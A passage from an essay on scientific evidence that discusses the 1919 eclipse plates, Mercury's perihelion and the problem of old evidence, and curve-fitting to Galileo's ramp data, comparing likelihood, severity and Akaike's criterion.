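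Dyson's team attributed the astrographic telescope's discrepant result to the sun's heat, which they said had distorted a mirror in the telescope. The philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that the team had no good reason to blame the telescope. They thought the plates from Principe were no better, and that Eddington's bias towards Einstein showed in how he treated the evidence. If they were right, the team's explanation was an ad hoc hypothesis.

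The timing is against this, because the observers at Sobral doubted the plates before anyone had measured the stars' positions on them. The telescope lay flat and received its light from a moving mirror. The observers developed the first four plates on the night after the eclipse, and at three in the morning on 30 May they noted a serious change of focus. They attributed it to the sun's heat expanding the mirror unevenly, and doubted "whether much can be got from these plates". In July the telescope was back in focus, although no one had adjusted it.

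The blur also added uncertainty to the deflection that the scatter did not show. If the heat had changed the scale of the pictures by the amount estimated from the plates, the deflection was 0.93. If it had only blurred them, the deflection was 1.52, which is nearer to Einstein's value than to Newton's. Dyson's team had no independent way to tell which had happened.

Eddington did not reject the plates either. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, shows from letters and worksheets that Dyson's staff at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates while Eddington worked separately on his own. Dyson had been sceptical of relativity, and wrote in 1920 that the result "was contrary to my expectations". In a draft of the report, Dyson averaged the results of the two Sobral telescopes to get 1.83. Eddington objected, "particularly because it makes the mean come so near the truth".

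That objection is to Eddington's credit, though it also shows that he already had a view of what the truth was. The night-time note doesn't settle everything, because the team measured the plates despite their doubts and decided how much weight to give them only after seeing the result. We can't be sure they would have been as strict with blurred plates that gave 1.75.

Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, accepts that the astronomers used the suspect plates both to arrive at the mirror hypothesis and to support it. She thinks this was legitimate because the plates could have shown that the mirror was sound. On the four-inch plates, the stars looked the same during the eclipse as in the later night-time photographs, but on the astrographic plates they looked quite different. The astronomers did not know the change in focus precisely enough to calculate a usable estimate of the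 error. Mayo notes that Newton's many defenders at the time did not contest the decision.

In *Novelty and the 1919 eclipse experiments*, Hudson (2003) finds a weakness in Mayo's case, arguing that evidence not used to build a hypothesis deserves preference at first sight. On that basis, Hudson partly restores Earman and Glymour's doubts about the eclipse. Mayo seems right about the mirror, because the evidence for a fault was the blur on the plates and not the unwelcome measurement. But the blur shows only that the plates were unreliable. It doesn't show that a sound mirror would have produced 1.75 arcseconds, so the plates should count for almost nothing for or against the predicted deflection.

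The astrographic plates hardly affect the conclusion. Even if we count them as favouring Newton by 5 to 1, and keep the 1% chance of a hidden fault in the four-inch telescope, the three sets of plates together favour Einstein by about 200 to 1. To reverse that result, someone would have to trust the blurred astrographic plates to about a tenth of an arcsecond while doubting the sharp ones.

In 1979 astronomers remeasured the surviving Sobral plates with modern equipment. According to *The Legacy of Einstein's Eclipse, Gravitational Lensing* (2019), the combined result from both telescopes was 1.87 arcseconds, with an error of 0.13. The astrographic plates alone gave about 1.55, with an error of 0.34, which favours Einstein by about 6 to 1, whereas the original analysis of those plates had favoured Newton. Remeasuring the plates could not remove any distortion caused by the mirror, but it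 did show that the original astrographic figure of 0.93 was unreliable.

Astronomers no longer need an eclipse for this test, because radio telescopes can observe distant sources in daylight, even when they appear close to the sun. In 2004 S. S. Shapiro and colleagues analysed twenty years of such observations and found that the bending agreed with Einstein's prediction to within a few hundredths of one per cent.

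### Popper's risk and Mayo's severity

The eclipse test impressed Popper because Einstein's theory could have failed it. The theory was incompatible with results that, in Popper's words, "everybody before Einstein would have expected". He counted a prediction as risky if people who did not know the theory would have expected something else. In terms of likelihood, the predicted result was improbable under the rival theories, so the likelihood ratio would be large if it occurred. Popper would not have put it that way, because he denied that any evidence makes a theory probable. He held that a theory that survives a risky test may be tentatively accepted.

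Mayo replaces risk with severity. A hypothesis passes a *severe test* if the result fits it and the test would very probably have given a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. She applies this to the claim that the deflection is greater than 0.87. If the true value were 0.87, the four-inch telescope would almost never have given a reading as high as 1.98, so the claim passes with a severity of nearly 1. On the same assumption, the Principe observations would have given a reading below 1.61 about 95% of the time, so the claim passes that test with a severity of about 0.95.

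Mayo's 0.95 describes how often the test would avoid a mistake, not the probability that a claim is true. It therefore does not contradict the likelihood ratio of 3.7 to 1 from the same two plates, even though it sounds more impressive. At that ratio, someone who had thought Einstein's and Newton's values equally probable, and ignored all others, would still give Newton's a 21% chance after seeing the Principe result.

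The two measures also answer different questions. If Einstein had predicted 5 arcseconds, the severity of the test for "more than 0.87" would still have been 0.95, but the likelihood ratio would have swung heavily to Newton. Mayo regards this narrowness as a strength. The eclipse could establish that light bends by more than Newton's law allows, whatever became of Einstein's ideas about space and time. The ratio compares the two theories directly, but only those two. (A theory that predicted 1.98 would have beaten Einstein's by about 2 to 1 on the four-inch plates, but nobody had one.)

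Severity has a clearer advantage when someone chooses which data to keep. Suppose the astronomers had been determined to discard any plates that disagreed with Einstein. The remaining plates would look just as good, and a likelihood ratio calculated from them alone would be just as large. The test would plainly fail Mayo's definition of severity, because the astronomers would have reported a good fit even if the theory were false. A likelihoodist can reach the same conclusion, but only by calculating how probable it was that the astronomers would *report* those results, which requires knowing how they chose them. The note of 30 May matters to both approaches because both depend on how the astronomers chose the plates.

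Mayo also thinks that Popper exaggerated the risk. In her blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose*, she argues that if the expeditions had found no bending, scientists would rightly have blamed the difficulty of measuring so small an effect. A test can have so little chance of detecting an effect that failing to detect it is not evidence against the effect.

Likelihoods support most of this argument but not its last step. Imagine an instrument that detects a real effect 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 1% of the time. A detection favours the effect by 20 to 1, while a failure counts against it by only about 1.24 to 1. A failure must count against the effect at least slightly, because a hypothesis that makes detection more probable makes failure less probable. How much the 1919 observations could have counted against Einstein's theory therefore depended on the telescope. A clear result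 of 0.87 from the four-inch plates would have counted strongly against the theory, while the same result from Principe would have counted only weakly against it.

### Did it matter that the bending was new?

Confirming the size of the deflection did not settle its cause. Several physicists accepted the measurement but tried to explain it without giving up Newton's law. H. F. Newall suggested that gas around the sun had refracted the starlight. Dyson and his colleagues had already calculated that this would require gas as dense as air at about 1/140 of atmospheric pressure, at a height of one solar radius above the surface. The physicist Frederick Lindemann added that comets passing through so much matter should have burned up. Alexander Anderson suggested that the earth's atmosphere had bent the light after cooling in the moon's shadow, but Eddington replied that the temperature had not fallen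 nearly enough.

Oliver Lodge believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Before the results came in, he had promised that he could explain the deflection Einstein predicted by changing the properties he assumed the ether had. Making this claim in advance did not impress his colleagues. Lindemann pointed out that Lodge needed a different constant for each effect he wanted to explain.

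Mayo draws on findings that the historian Stephen Brush published in 1989 about how physicists judged this evidence. Brush found that they gave the bending of starlight less weight than Einstein's explanation of a long-known irregularity in Mercury's orbit. If the newness of a fact gave it extra weight, the bending should have counted for more. Physicists had tried for decades to explain Mercury's orbit within Newton's theory and had failed, but nobody had yet had time to look for other explanations of the bending. In Brush's words, the bending "could not become reliable evidence for Einstein's theory until those alternatives failed".

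The likelihood ratio of 80 million to one compares Einstein's value with 0.87, not with Newton's law combined with a lens of gas. By 1921 physicists had examined and rejected the proposed alternatives, which made the bending on the same plates stronger evidence for Einstein than it had been on the day of the announcement.

Brush also saw a double standard in the preference for new facts. People worry that a theorist who knows the facts will adjust the theory to fit them, but an observer who knows the prediction can just as easily adjust the measurements. Einstein could not have fitted his theory to the eclipse plates, which did not exist in 1915, but Dyson and Eddington knew the predicted value when they decided what to do with the blurred ones.

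Defenders of novelty can answer that Brush has refuted only the crudest version of their view, which counts a fact as novel only if it was unknown when the theory was proposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elie Zahar and others instead count a fact as novel if the theorist did not use it in building the theory. Alan Musgrave counts a fact as novel if the best rival theory does not predict it. By either standard, Mercury's orbit can be as novel as the bending of starlight, so the physicists' preference for Mercury's orbit as evidence is no objection to the view that novelty matters. Mercury's orbit meets Zahar's standard only if Einstein did not use it in constructing the theory, so applying that standard requires knowing how he worked.

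## Mercury's orbit: a known fact that still counted

The irregularity in Mercury's orbit had puzzled astronomers for more than half a century before Einstein explained it in 1915. They had tried to account for it within Newton's theory by proposing an unseen planet. The same idea had already solved a similar problem with Uranus.

### Two unseen planets

By the 1840s, Uranus was clearly straying from the path astronomers had calculated for it. They had calculated that path from Newton's law of gravity and a list of the bodies that pull on the planet, with the auxiliary assumption that the list was complete. Unless the observations were at fault, either the law was wrong or the list was incomplete, but the failed prediction did not show which.

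Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England kept Newton's law of gravity and questioned whether all the planets were known. Each worked out where an unknown planet would have to be to pull Uranus off course by the observed amounts. In 1846 the Berlin astronomer Johann Gottlieb Galle looked where Le Verrier suggested and found Neptune close to the predicted place.

Philosophers know the difficulty of choosing between the law and the list as the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Costa (2025), in *Evidence and Elimination*, notes that if one failed prediction were enough to refute a theory, astronomers should have given up Newton's law as soon as Uranus departed from its predicted orbit.

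Le Verrier and Adams had chosen the new planet's position to fit the deviations of Uranus, so their hypothesis did not predict those deviations. But it did predict what Galle would see, and that prediction was risky. There might have been no planet to find. Even if there was one, a planet placed at random along the narrow band of sky where the planets move would lie within five degrees of a given point only about one time in 36.

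Mercury's orbit is an ellipse, and its *perihelion*, the point nearest the sun, slowly moves around the sun. Seen from the earth, the perihelion advances by 5,599 arcseconds a century. A slow wobble of the earth's axis accounts for about 5,025 of these, and the pull of the other planets accounts for another 531. That leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained, or one degree in more than eight thousand years.

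Le Verrier and others suggested that an undiscovered planet inside Mercury's orbit, which they named Vulcan, was responsible. Several observers reported seeing it, but nobody could confirm the sightings, and interest faded.

### When a repair is ad hoc

The Vulcan hypothesis was not ad hoc, because it could be tested independently. A planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should sometimes have been visible near the sun, or as a dark spot crossing it. Le Verrier had used the same reasoning to predict Neptune, which astronomers found, but they never found Vulcan. The hypothesis would have become ad hoc only if its supporters had responded to each failed search by making the planet smaller or darker, with no new way to detect it.

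Astronomers also proposed rings of matter around the sun, or a slight flattening of the sun itself. In 1895 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested that gravity might not weaken exactly with the square of the distance. An exponent of about 2.00000016 instead of 2 would produce the missing 43 arcseconds. Jefferys and Berger (1992), in *Ockham's Razor and Bayesian Analysis*, point out that all these repairs had something adjustable: the mass and orbit of a planet, the mass and location of a ring, the amount of flattening, or the exponent.

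The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered a test for such repairs. He described science as organised into *research programmes*, each with a hard core of central claims, such as Newton's laws, and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that scientists may change when a prediction fails. A programme is *progressive* if the changes lead to new predictions that observers then confirm, and *degenerating* if the changes only protect the core from awkward results. Proposing Neptune was a progressive change, while the repairs for Mercury protected Newton's law without leading to any confirmed discovery.

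Lakatos's test often can't be settled until late. Before the searches for Vulcan, an astronomer could see that the hypothesis predicted something new, but not whether anyone would find it. The test also doesn't measure how much worse a degenerating programme is than its rival. To measure this, we need to assign a probability to the observation under a theory that could have accommodated many different values.

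### Averaging over the possible values

In 1921 Charles Lane Poor, an astronomer at Columbia University who rejected relativity, argued that rings of matter could explain Mercury's motion. He gave the unexplained advance as 41.6 arcseconds a century, with a probable error of 1.4, or a standard deviation of about 2.0. Jefferys and Berger used these figures to compare Einstein's theory with a Newtonian theory that has one adjustable parameter.

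Einstein's theory has no such parameter. It predicts that in each orbit the perihelion advances by the angle

$$\frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where *G* is the constant of gravity, *M* the mass of the sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the long axis of Mercury's orbit, and *e* a number that measures how elongated the orbit is. Astronomers had already measured all five. The result is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century. Poor gave Einstein's prediction as 42.9, close to the modern value of 42.98.

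The adjustable theory fits the measurement better than Einstein's theory does, by about 1.2 to 1, when its parameter is set to produce exactly 41.6. But that setting was chosen to match the measurement. To judge how strongly the theory predicted the result, we have to consider all the settings it could have had beforehand.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the parameter could have taken five equally probable values, leading to advances of −80, −40, 0, 40 and 80 arcseconds. (A negative advance means the perihelion moves backwards.) Only the value that gives 40 makes a measurement of 41.6 at all probable, so the theory's likelihood is one fifth of what it would be with that value alone. This is the *averaged likelihood*, the likelihood of a theory averaged over the values its adjustable parameters could have taken before anyone saw the data.

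Jefferys and Berger replaced the five values with a continuous range. They assumed that small departures from Newton's law were more probable than large ones, because the law had worked well elsewhere, and that advances and retreats were equally probable. So they used a bell curve centred on zero. They gave it a standard deviation of 50 arcseconds a century, because anything that moved Mercury's perihelion by 100 would also have disturbed Venus, the earth and Mars enough for astronomers to notice.

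The measured value is the true advance plus measurement error. When two independent quantities that follow bell curves are added, the squares of their standard deviations add. The measured value therefore has a standard deviation of √(50² + 2²), or about 50.04.

The height of each bell curve at 41.6 gives the probability per arcsecond of a measurement there. For Einstein's theory it is

$$\frac{1}{2.0\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(41.6-42.9)^2}{2\times 2.0^2}\right)=0.199\times 0.810=0.161$$

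and for the adjustable Newtonian theory it is

$$\frac{1}{50.04\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{41.6^2}{2\times 50.04^2}\right)=0.00797\times 0.708=0.00564$$

Dividing the first by the second gives 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein.

In each line, the first number depends on how widely the theory spreads its probability, and the second on how far the measurement lies from the centre of the curve. The second numbers differ by a factor of only 1.14. The remaining factor of 25 comes from the widths, 50.04 and 2.0. Both theories are consistent with 41.6, but the Newtonian one is consistent with so many other values that it gives little probability to any particular one.

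Jefferys and Berger call 28.6 to 1 "moderately strong evidence". Someone who started with odds of 100 to 1 against Einstein's theory would give it a probability of only about 22% after considering Mercury. The eclipse plates gave a ratio of about 200 to 1, even with an allowance for hidden faults, but that ratio compares Einstein's value with a single Newtonian value, while the Mercury ratio compares it with a range of possible repairs to Newton's theory.

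### Choosing the spread

The main objection to this method is that the answer depends on how widely the adjustable theory's predictions are spread, which someone has to choose. Repeating the calculation with other standard deviations gives these ratios.

| Assumed standard deviation (arcseconds a century) | Ratio in favour of Einstein |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 17,000 to 1 |
| 20 | 69 to 1 |
| 42 | 27.8 to 1 |
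| 50 | 28.6 to 1 |
| 100 | 44 to 1 |
| 1,000 | about 400 to 1 |

The Newtonian theory gives little probability to an advance as large as 41.6 if the spread is narrow, and puts most of its probability on values that did not occur if the spread is wide. An unscrupulous critic could therefore make the theory look as bad as they liked by allowing enormous values for its parameter.

No choice of standard deviation lets a defender of Newton bring the ratio below 27.76. Jefferys and Berger also dropped the assumption of a bell curve and found that the ratio is at least about 15 to 1 for any distribution that is symmetrical about zero and falls away on both sides.

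Those conditions still rule out some distributions that a Newtonian might prefer. If a repair can only push the perihelion forward, the backward half of the bell curve is dropped and the forward half is doubled, which lowers the ratio from 28.6 to about 14. Centring the curve on 40, with a standard deviation of 10, lowers the ratio to about 4. But a Newtonian would need a reason to expect 40 that did not come from Mercury's orbit, and nobody had one.

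Further evidence can also change what a repair could plausibly have predicted. Costa models the Vulcan hypothesis with a standard deviation of 20 and treats the failed searches as a measurement that found no effect, with an error of 5. The ratio in favour of Einstein rises to more than 10<sup>17</sup> to 1. That ratio depends heavily on the error of 5, which Costa assumes for illustration. With an error of 10, the same model gives about 1.8 million to 1. The searches did count heavily against Vulcan, but how heavily is uncertain by a factor of billions.

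An adjustable parameter does not always ruin a hypothesis. Costa compares two explanations of the deviations of Uranus: errors of measurement, or an unseen planet in a given place whose pull could be of any strength. The ratio in favour of the planet is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\lambda}}\exp\left(\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,z^2\right)$$

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations by which the planet's expected pattern stands out from the errors. The square root of *λ* compares the range of possible strengths with the precision to which the data can measure the strength. If the range is 100 times as wide as that precision, the adjustable strength makes the ratio 100 times less favorable to the planet hypothesis. If the pattern stands out by two standard deviations, the ratio is about 14 to 1 against the planet. At three the two explanations are nearly level, and at five the ratio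 is about 2,700 to 1 in favor of the planet.

Costa's conclusion that Neptune's existence was virtually certain before Galle looked is too strong, because the calculation compares a planet only with errors of measurement. The same comparison would have favoured Vulcan by more than 10<sup>92</sup> to 1, since Mercury's anomaly was more than 20 standard deviations from zero. Such a ratio shows that the anomaly was not just an error of measurement, but it cannot show whether the cause was a planet or a fault in Newton's law.

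Einstein's success also depended on an auxiliary assumption, because his 43 arcseconds matched the unexplained advance only if nothing else contributed to it. Mayo's 2017 post *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson, & the problem of old evidence* describes the physicist Robert Dicke's claim in the 1960s that the sun was slightly flattened. A flattened sun would produce some of the advance by Newtonian gravity alone. If it had produced 4 arcseconds, Poor's figure would have fallen to 37.6, and the 28.6 to 1 in favour of Einstein would have fallen to about 1 to 1. Dicke had a rival theory whose adjustable parameter let it match the smaller value. In a comment on Mayo's post, Jefferys writes that the sun turned out not to be nearly flat enough to save Dicke's theory.

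### The problem of old evidence

The calculation of 28.6 to 1 treats 41.6 as a result that might have come out differently. But by 1915 astronomers had known of the anomaly for decades. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that this makes it impossible for a Bayesian to count Mercury's orbit in Einstein's favour. For a single theory *T* and an observation *E*, Bayes's rule is

$$P(T \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(E)} \times P(T)$$

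Many Bayesians take a probability to be a person's degree of belief. Someone who is certain of *E* gives it a probability of 1, and must also give it a probability of 1 on the assumption that *T*, or any other theory, is true. The fraction is then 1 divided by 1, so the probability of *T* does not change. Glymour thought it absurd to conclude that old evidence cannot confirm a new theory. Scientists rely on such evidence all the time, as Newton did when he argued for universal gravitation from Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

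Allowing a little doubt about *E* makes almost no difference. If the probability of *E* is 99%, the fraction cannot exceed 1/0.99, so the fact can raise the theory's probability by at most about 1% of its value.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, splits the difficulty into two questions. The first is why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for relativity when it no longer changes anyone's opinion. The second is why Einstein became more confident in November 1915, although he had learned nothing new about Mercury. A good answer to the first may not answer the second.

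### As if nobody knew

One reply, which the philosopher Colin Howson defended in the 1980s, is to ask how probable the fact would be for someone who did not know it. A Bayesian removes Mercury's anomaly from the background knowledge and then asks how much learning about it would raise the odds on Einstein's theory. Jefferys and Berger in effect did this.

Jefferys (2007), in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, argues that Glymour's problem rests on an elementary mistake. If the anomaly has a probability of 1 under every theory, it has a probability of 1 even under Newton's unmodified theory, which predicts no anomaly. Jefferys imagines that Glymour has a friend, Tom, who shares his initial opinion of Einstein's theory but has never heard of Mercury's anomaly. When Glymour mentions it, Tom can update on it as usual and becomes much more confident in the theory, while Glymour's reasoning forbids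 Glymour to change his own opinion. The two then disagree despite having the same information, only because they learned it at different times. Jefferys concludes that Glymour proved only that nobody may count the same evidence twice.

That is a good explanation of why Mercury's orbit is evidence, but it requires an opinion that nobody may ever have held. A story can stipulate what Tom thought of relativity before he heard about Mercury, but it is harder to say what physicists in 1915 would have thought if no one had noticed the anomaly. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that a known fact is often entangled with other beliefs, so a person can't remove it without changing them too. In some cases nobody would have devised the theory without that fact.

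Howson later gave up the reply. In *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), he objects that it is inconsistent if probabilities are a person's own degrees of belief, because people must then give a probability of 1 to what they know. He turned to an older form of Bayesianism, in which a probability measures how strongly some stated information supports a claim. On that view, Mercury's observed motion had a tiny probability given Newton's theory and the rest of 1915 physics, and a probability of almost 1 given Einstein's, regardless of when anyone learned of the motion.

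Howson's ratio is enormous because he compares Einstein's theory with Newton's unmodified one, which he regards as the only serious alternative at the time. Jefferys and Berger's ratio is smaller, 28.6 to 1, because they allow for modifications to Newton's theory. Howson still needs a prior probability for Einstein's theory, but he argues that the exact figure is unimportant because physicists thought well enough of the theory's simplicity and unity.

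Mayo raises a different objection, that treating every known fact as unknown makes it irrelevant whether someone used the fact to devise the theory. A hypothesis that gravity departs from Newton's law by exactly enough to give 41.6 arcseconds would then score slightly better than Einstein's theory. A Bayesian can answer, as with the trick pack of cards, that such a hypothesis started with only a small share of the prior probability. Averaging makes the same correction, but only if the person doing the calculation remembers the other possible settings.

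### Learning what a theory implies

Garber accepts that something like the first reply can explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence, but he doesn't think it explains Einstein's change of mind. Einstein already knew about the anomaly, but his confidence rose when he discovered in November 1915 that his theory implied it. Garber proposes that this discovery is the new information.

A standard Bayesian can't make such a discovery. The rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner would have seen all the theory's consequences as soon as it was written down. Garber thinks this is too much to ask, since not knowing the first prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many books the Library of Congress holds. He therefore treats "the theory implies the fact" as a statement a person can be unsure of, and shows that learning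 it can raise the theory's probability without breaking the remaining rules.

Garber shows only that this *can* happen. Richard Jeffrey, also writing in 1983, tried to state when it does. His argument assumes that a theory becomes no less probable when we learn that it implies either the fact or its opposite. Sprenger finds no reason to believe this. A theory that answers more questions has more ways to be wrong, even if scientists have good reason to investigate it. The philosopher John Earman noticed that the assumption also has an odd result. If a scientist initially thinks a theory is as likely to imply the fact as its opposite, then learning that it implies the fact must at least double the theory's probability. Jeffrey's account therefore cannot apply when that scientist already thinks the theory is more probable than not.

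Howson's deeper objection is that Garber treats a piece of mathematics as the evidence, whereas physicists, including Einstein, thought that Mercury's *motion* confirmed the theory. If astronomers had measured an anomaly of 5 arcseconds, the mathematics would have been the same, but the measurement would have counted against the theory. Howson grants that the derivation raised Einstein's confidence, but points out that a drug might have done so too without being evidence for relativity.

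Einstein's derivation showed for the first time what probability his theory gave to Mercury's motion, but the motion itself was the evidence for the theory. On this reading, Garber explains when Einstein's opinion changed, and Howson explains what justified the change.

Sprenger's own proposal combines the two. He imagines a scientist who understands the theories but lacks the full record of observations and cannot see every consequence of a theory at once. The proposal relies on three conditions:

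- If the theory is true and implies the fact, the fact is certain.
- If the theory is false, learning that it implies the fact doesn't alter the probability of the fact.
- If the theory is true but does not imply the fact, the fact is not too probable.

Sprenger defends the second condition with a story about Steven, who has had to cancel a skiing holiday. If Steven mentions that he would have bought a new winter jacket for the trip, we have no more reason than before to expect him to buy one.

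Suppose that this scientist gives the theory a probability of 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it implies the fact, whether or not the theory is true. Suppose also that the fact has a probability of 5% unless the theory is true and implies it. Given the fact alone, the theory's probability is about 35%. Once the scientist learns that the theory implies the fact, it rises to about 69%. If someone had designed the theory to imply the fact, the scientist would learn nothing at the second step, and Sprenger concludes that the theory would gain no further support.

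Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, do not require the theory to strictly imply the fact. Their scientist learns that the theory explains the fact satisfactorily, and also considers whether its nearest competitor does. Under four conditions on how these judgements relate to the theory's truth, learning that the theory explains the fact makes the theory more probable, however certain the fact already was. Howson objects that if the scientist's background knowledge includes the standards for a good explanation, it already settles whether the theory meets them, so the scientist cannot be in doubt about it. Kinney (2019) argues that both this proposal and Sprenger's are "either unsound or under-motivated".

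Eva and Hartmann (2019) write in *On the Origins of Old Evidence* that none of the solutions is considered definitive. They suggest that a known fact supports a theory when we become more confident that only that theory can account for it. That fits the history of Mercury well, since the failures of Vulcan, the rings and the altered exponent each left fewer alternatives to Einstein's theory.

### What Einstein could adjust

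None of these replies settles whether Einstein used Mercury's orbit to build his theory, though he certainly had it in mind. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, cites a 1907 letter in which Einstein hoped that a new theory of gravity would explain the anomaly. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso, an engineer, calculated Mercury's advance from an early version of the theory. They first got 1,821 arcseconds a century because they used a solar mass ten times too large, and the corrected figure was 18.

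Einstein kept quiet about this failure and stayed with the theory for another two years. He gave it up in the autumn of 1915, after finding that it could not treat rotation as he wanted. The historian Michel Janssen thinks that rotation was decisive. Weinstein argues that Einstein connected the problems of rotation and Mercury's orbit because he had used the same method of approximation for both, and Einstein mentioned them together in a letter that September. He may therefore have abandoned the old equations partly because of Mercury. That leaves some doubt about whether Mercury's orbit counts as a novel fact on a strict reading of Zahar's standard, which requires that the theorist did not use the fact.

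But Einstein could not work out equations that would give 43 just from knowing that 18 was wrong. He found the new equations by requiring that they keep the same form in every system of coordinates. The advance they predicted was exactly 2.4 times the earlier figure, and they contained no number he could have adjusted if the answer had come out as 30 or 60. On the day he submitted the result, he told the mathematician David Hilbert that he had derived it without any "guiding hypotheses".

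Einstein could still have discarded one theory after another until something matched. That would weaken the result for anyone who, like Mayo, counts the procedure as part of the evidence. If he had worked through ten theories without adjustable parameters and published the one that fitted, a lucky match would have been up to ten times as probable as with a single attempt. Weinstein describes only two failed calculations, the one that gave 18 and one that Besso made in 1914 from a rival theory by the physicist Gunnar Nordström. With the successful calculation, that makes three attempts, which would weaken the evidence by a factor of three at most.

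Mercury's orbit was strong evidence for general relativity, even though astronomers already knew about it, because Einstein had little freedom to fit his theory to it. Newcomb could match the measured advance exactly by adjusting the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, but he could have matched an advance of 18 or 80 arcseconds per century just as well.

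## Galileo's rolling ball: fitting a curve to data already in hand

Newcomb matched Mercury's advance by adjusting only one number. A formula with more adjustable numbers can match more measurements in the same way. Anyone who fits a curve to data faces this problem, and Jefferys and Berger illustrate it with measurements that Galileo made in 1608.

### A curve through every point

Galileo let a ball roll down a ramp on a table and fly off the end. He released it from seven heights and noted how far it travelled horizontally before it hit the floor. His unit was the punto, which R Documentation's *Galileo data on falling bodies* gives as 169/180 of a millimetre. The historian Stillman Drake rediscovered the notes in the 1970s, and the release heights come from a reconstruction of the experiment.

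Jefferys and Berger fitted two formulas to these data. One is a quadratic, which contains the height *h* and its square:

$$\text{distance} = 199.9 + 0.7083\,h - 0.0003437\,h^2$$

The other is a polynomial of the sixth degree, which contains every power of *h* up to the sixth.

| Release height (punti) | Measured distance | Quadratic | Sixth-degree polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 253 | 267 | 253 |
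| 200 | 337 | 328 | 337 |
| 300 | 395 | 381 | 395 |
| 450 | 451 | 449 | 451 |
| 600 | 495 | 501 | 495 |
| 800 | 534 | 547 | 534 |
| 1,000 | 573 | 565 | 573 |

The quadratic misses the measurements by 2 to 14 punti. The sixth-degree polynomial passes through all seven, but it would have done so whatever Galileo had measured. It has seven adjustable parameters, one for each power of *h* and one constant, and seven measurements at different heights give seven equations with exactly one solution.

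We can always construct a solution. For each height, we write a sixth-degree curve that equals 1 at that height and 0 at the other six. If we multiply each curve by the distance measured at its height and add the seven together, the sum passes through every point. The same method works for the seven digits of a telephone number. In general, a polynomial of degree *n* − 1 can pass through any *n* points.

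The exact curve predicts poorly beyond the data. For a release from 1,200 punti it predicts a distance of 1,061, although the ball travelled only 573 from a height of 1,000. Dickey and Arnold (1995), in *Teaching Statistics with Data of Historic Significance*, point out that the ball can never land beyond the point where the line of the ramp, if extended, would meet the floor. They estimate this limit at 888 punti.

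The exact curve's prediction is also sensitive to small errors. Suppose Galileo had recorded 452 instead of 451 for the release from 450, a difference of less than a millimetre. The exact curve's prediction for 1,200 would drop by 125 punti, while the quadratic's would drop by about half a punto.

### Fitting the errors

Every measurement reflects both a real pattern and some accidental error, such as a ball released slightly late or a landing mark misread. A flexible curve that passes exactly through each point fits the errors as well as the pattern, which is called *overfitting*. The errors will be different next time, so the curve will predict new data badly.

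One way to detect it is to hold back some of the data. If we fit several formulas to Galileo's six lower releases and use them to predict the seventh, we get these results. (With six points, the exact curve is of the fifth degree.)

| Formula fitted to six measurements | Adjustable parameters | Predicted distance from 1,000 punti (measured: 573) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact polynomial | 6 | 389 |
| Cubic | 4 | 600 |
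| Quadratic | 3 | 519 |
| Law from the physics of the ramp | 2 | 570 |

The exact curve predicts that a ball released from 1,000 punti will land much closer to the table than one released from 800. It fits the first six measurements perfectly, but its prediction is the worst of the four.

A formula can also be too rigid, or rigid in the wrong way. The quadratic does worse than the cubic, even though the cubic has an extra parameter. The quadratic implies that the distance peaks at a release height of about 1,030 punti and then shrinks, so that a ball released from 2,300 punti would drop almost straight down off the end of the ramp. Jefferys and Berger had called this extrapolation reasonable. Dickey and Arnold noticed the same absurdity when they fitted a quadratic to Galileo's companion experiment.

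Jefferys and Berger corrected the mistake in an erratum. The physics of a ball leaving a sloping ramp gives

$$h = \frac{A D^2}{1 + B D}$$

where *D* is the distance and *A* and *B* are adjustable parameters. Dickey and Arnold found that this law misses Galileo's seven distances by only about 2.6 punti on average, far less than the quadratic does. Its advantage comes from having the right form as well as from having few parameters.

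### Akaike's estimate

Holding data back is wasteful when there are only seven measurements. In 1973 the Japanese statistician Hirotugu Akaike found a way to estimate, from the fit to all the data, how accurately a formula would predict new data of the same kind. The estimate is

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term is the natural logarithm of the best-fitting curve's likelihood, and a higher score is better. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

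The penalty of one per parameter corrects for two effects of equal size. Adjusting a parameter fits the curve to some of the errors in the old data, which raises the log-likelihood of those data by a half on average. Those errors will not recur, so fitting them lowers the log-likelihood of new data by a half on average. The log-likelihood of the old data therefore overstates the expected log-likelihood of new data by one for each parameter.

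To apply this to Galileo's data, we need to know how large his errors were. *Statistical Sleuth in R* fits a cubic that leaves a scatter of about 4 punti, so we'll assume the errors follow a bell curve with that standard deviation. The log-likelihood is then lower than that of a perfect fit by the sum of the squared misses divided by 32 (2 × 4²).

| Formula | *k* | Sum of squared misses | Log-likelihood, relative to a perfect fit | Akaike's score |
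|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law from physics | 2 | 33 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 744 | −23.3 | −26.3 |
| Cubic | 4 | 48 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
| Sixth-degree polynomial | 7 | 0 | 0 | −7.0 |

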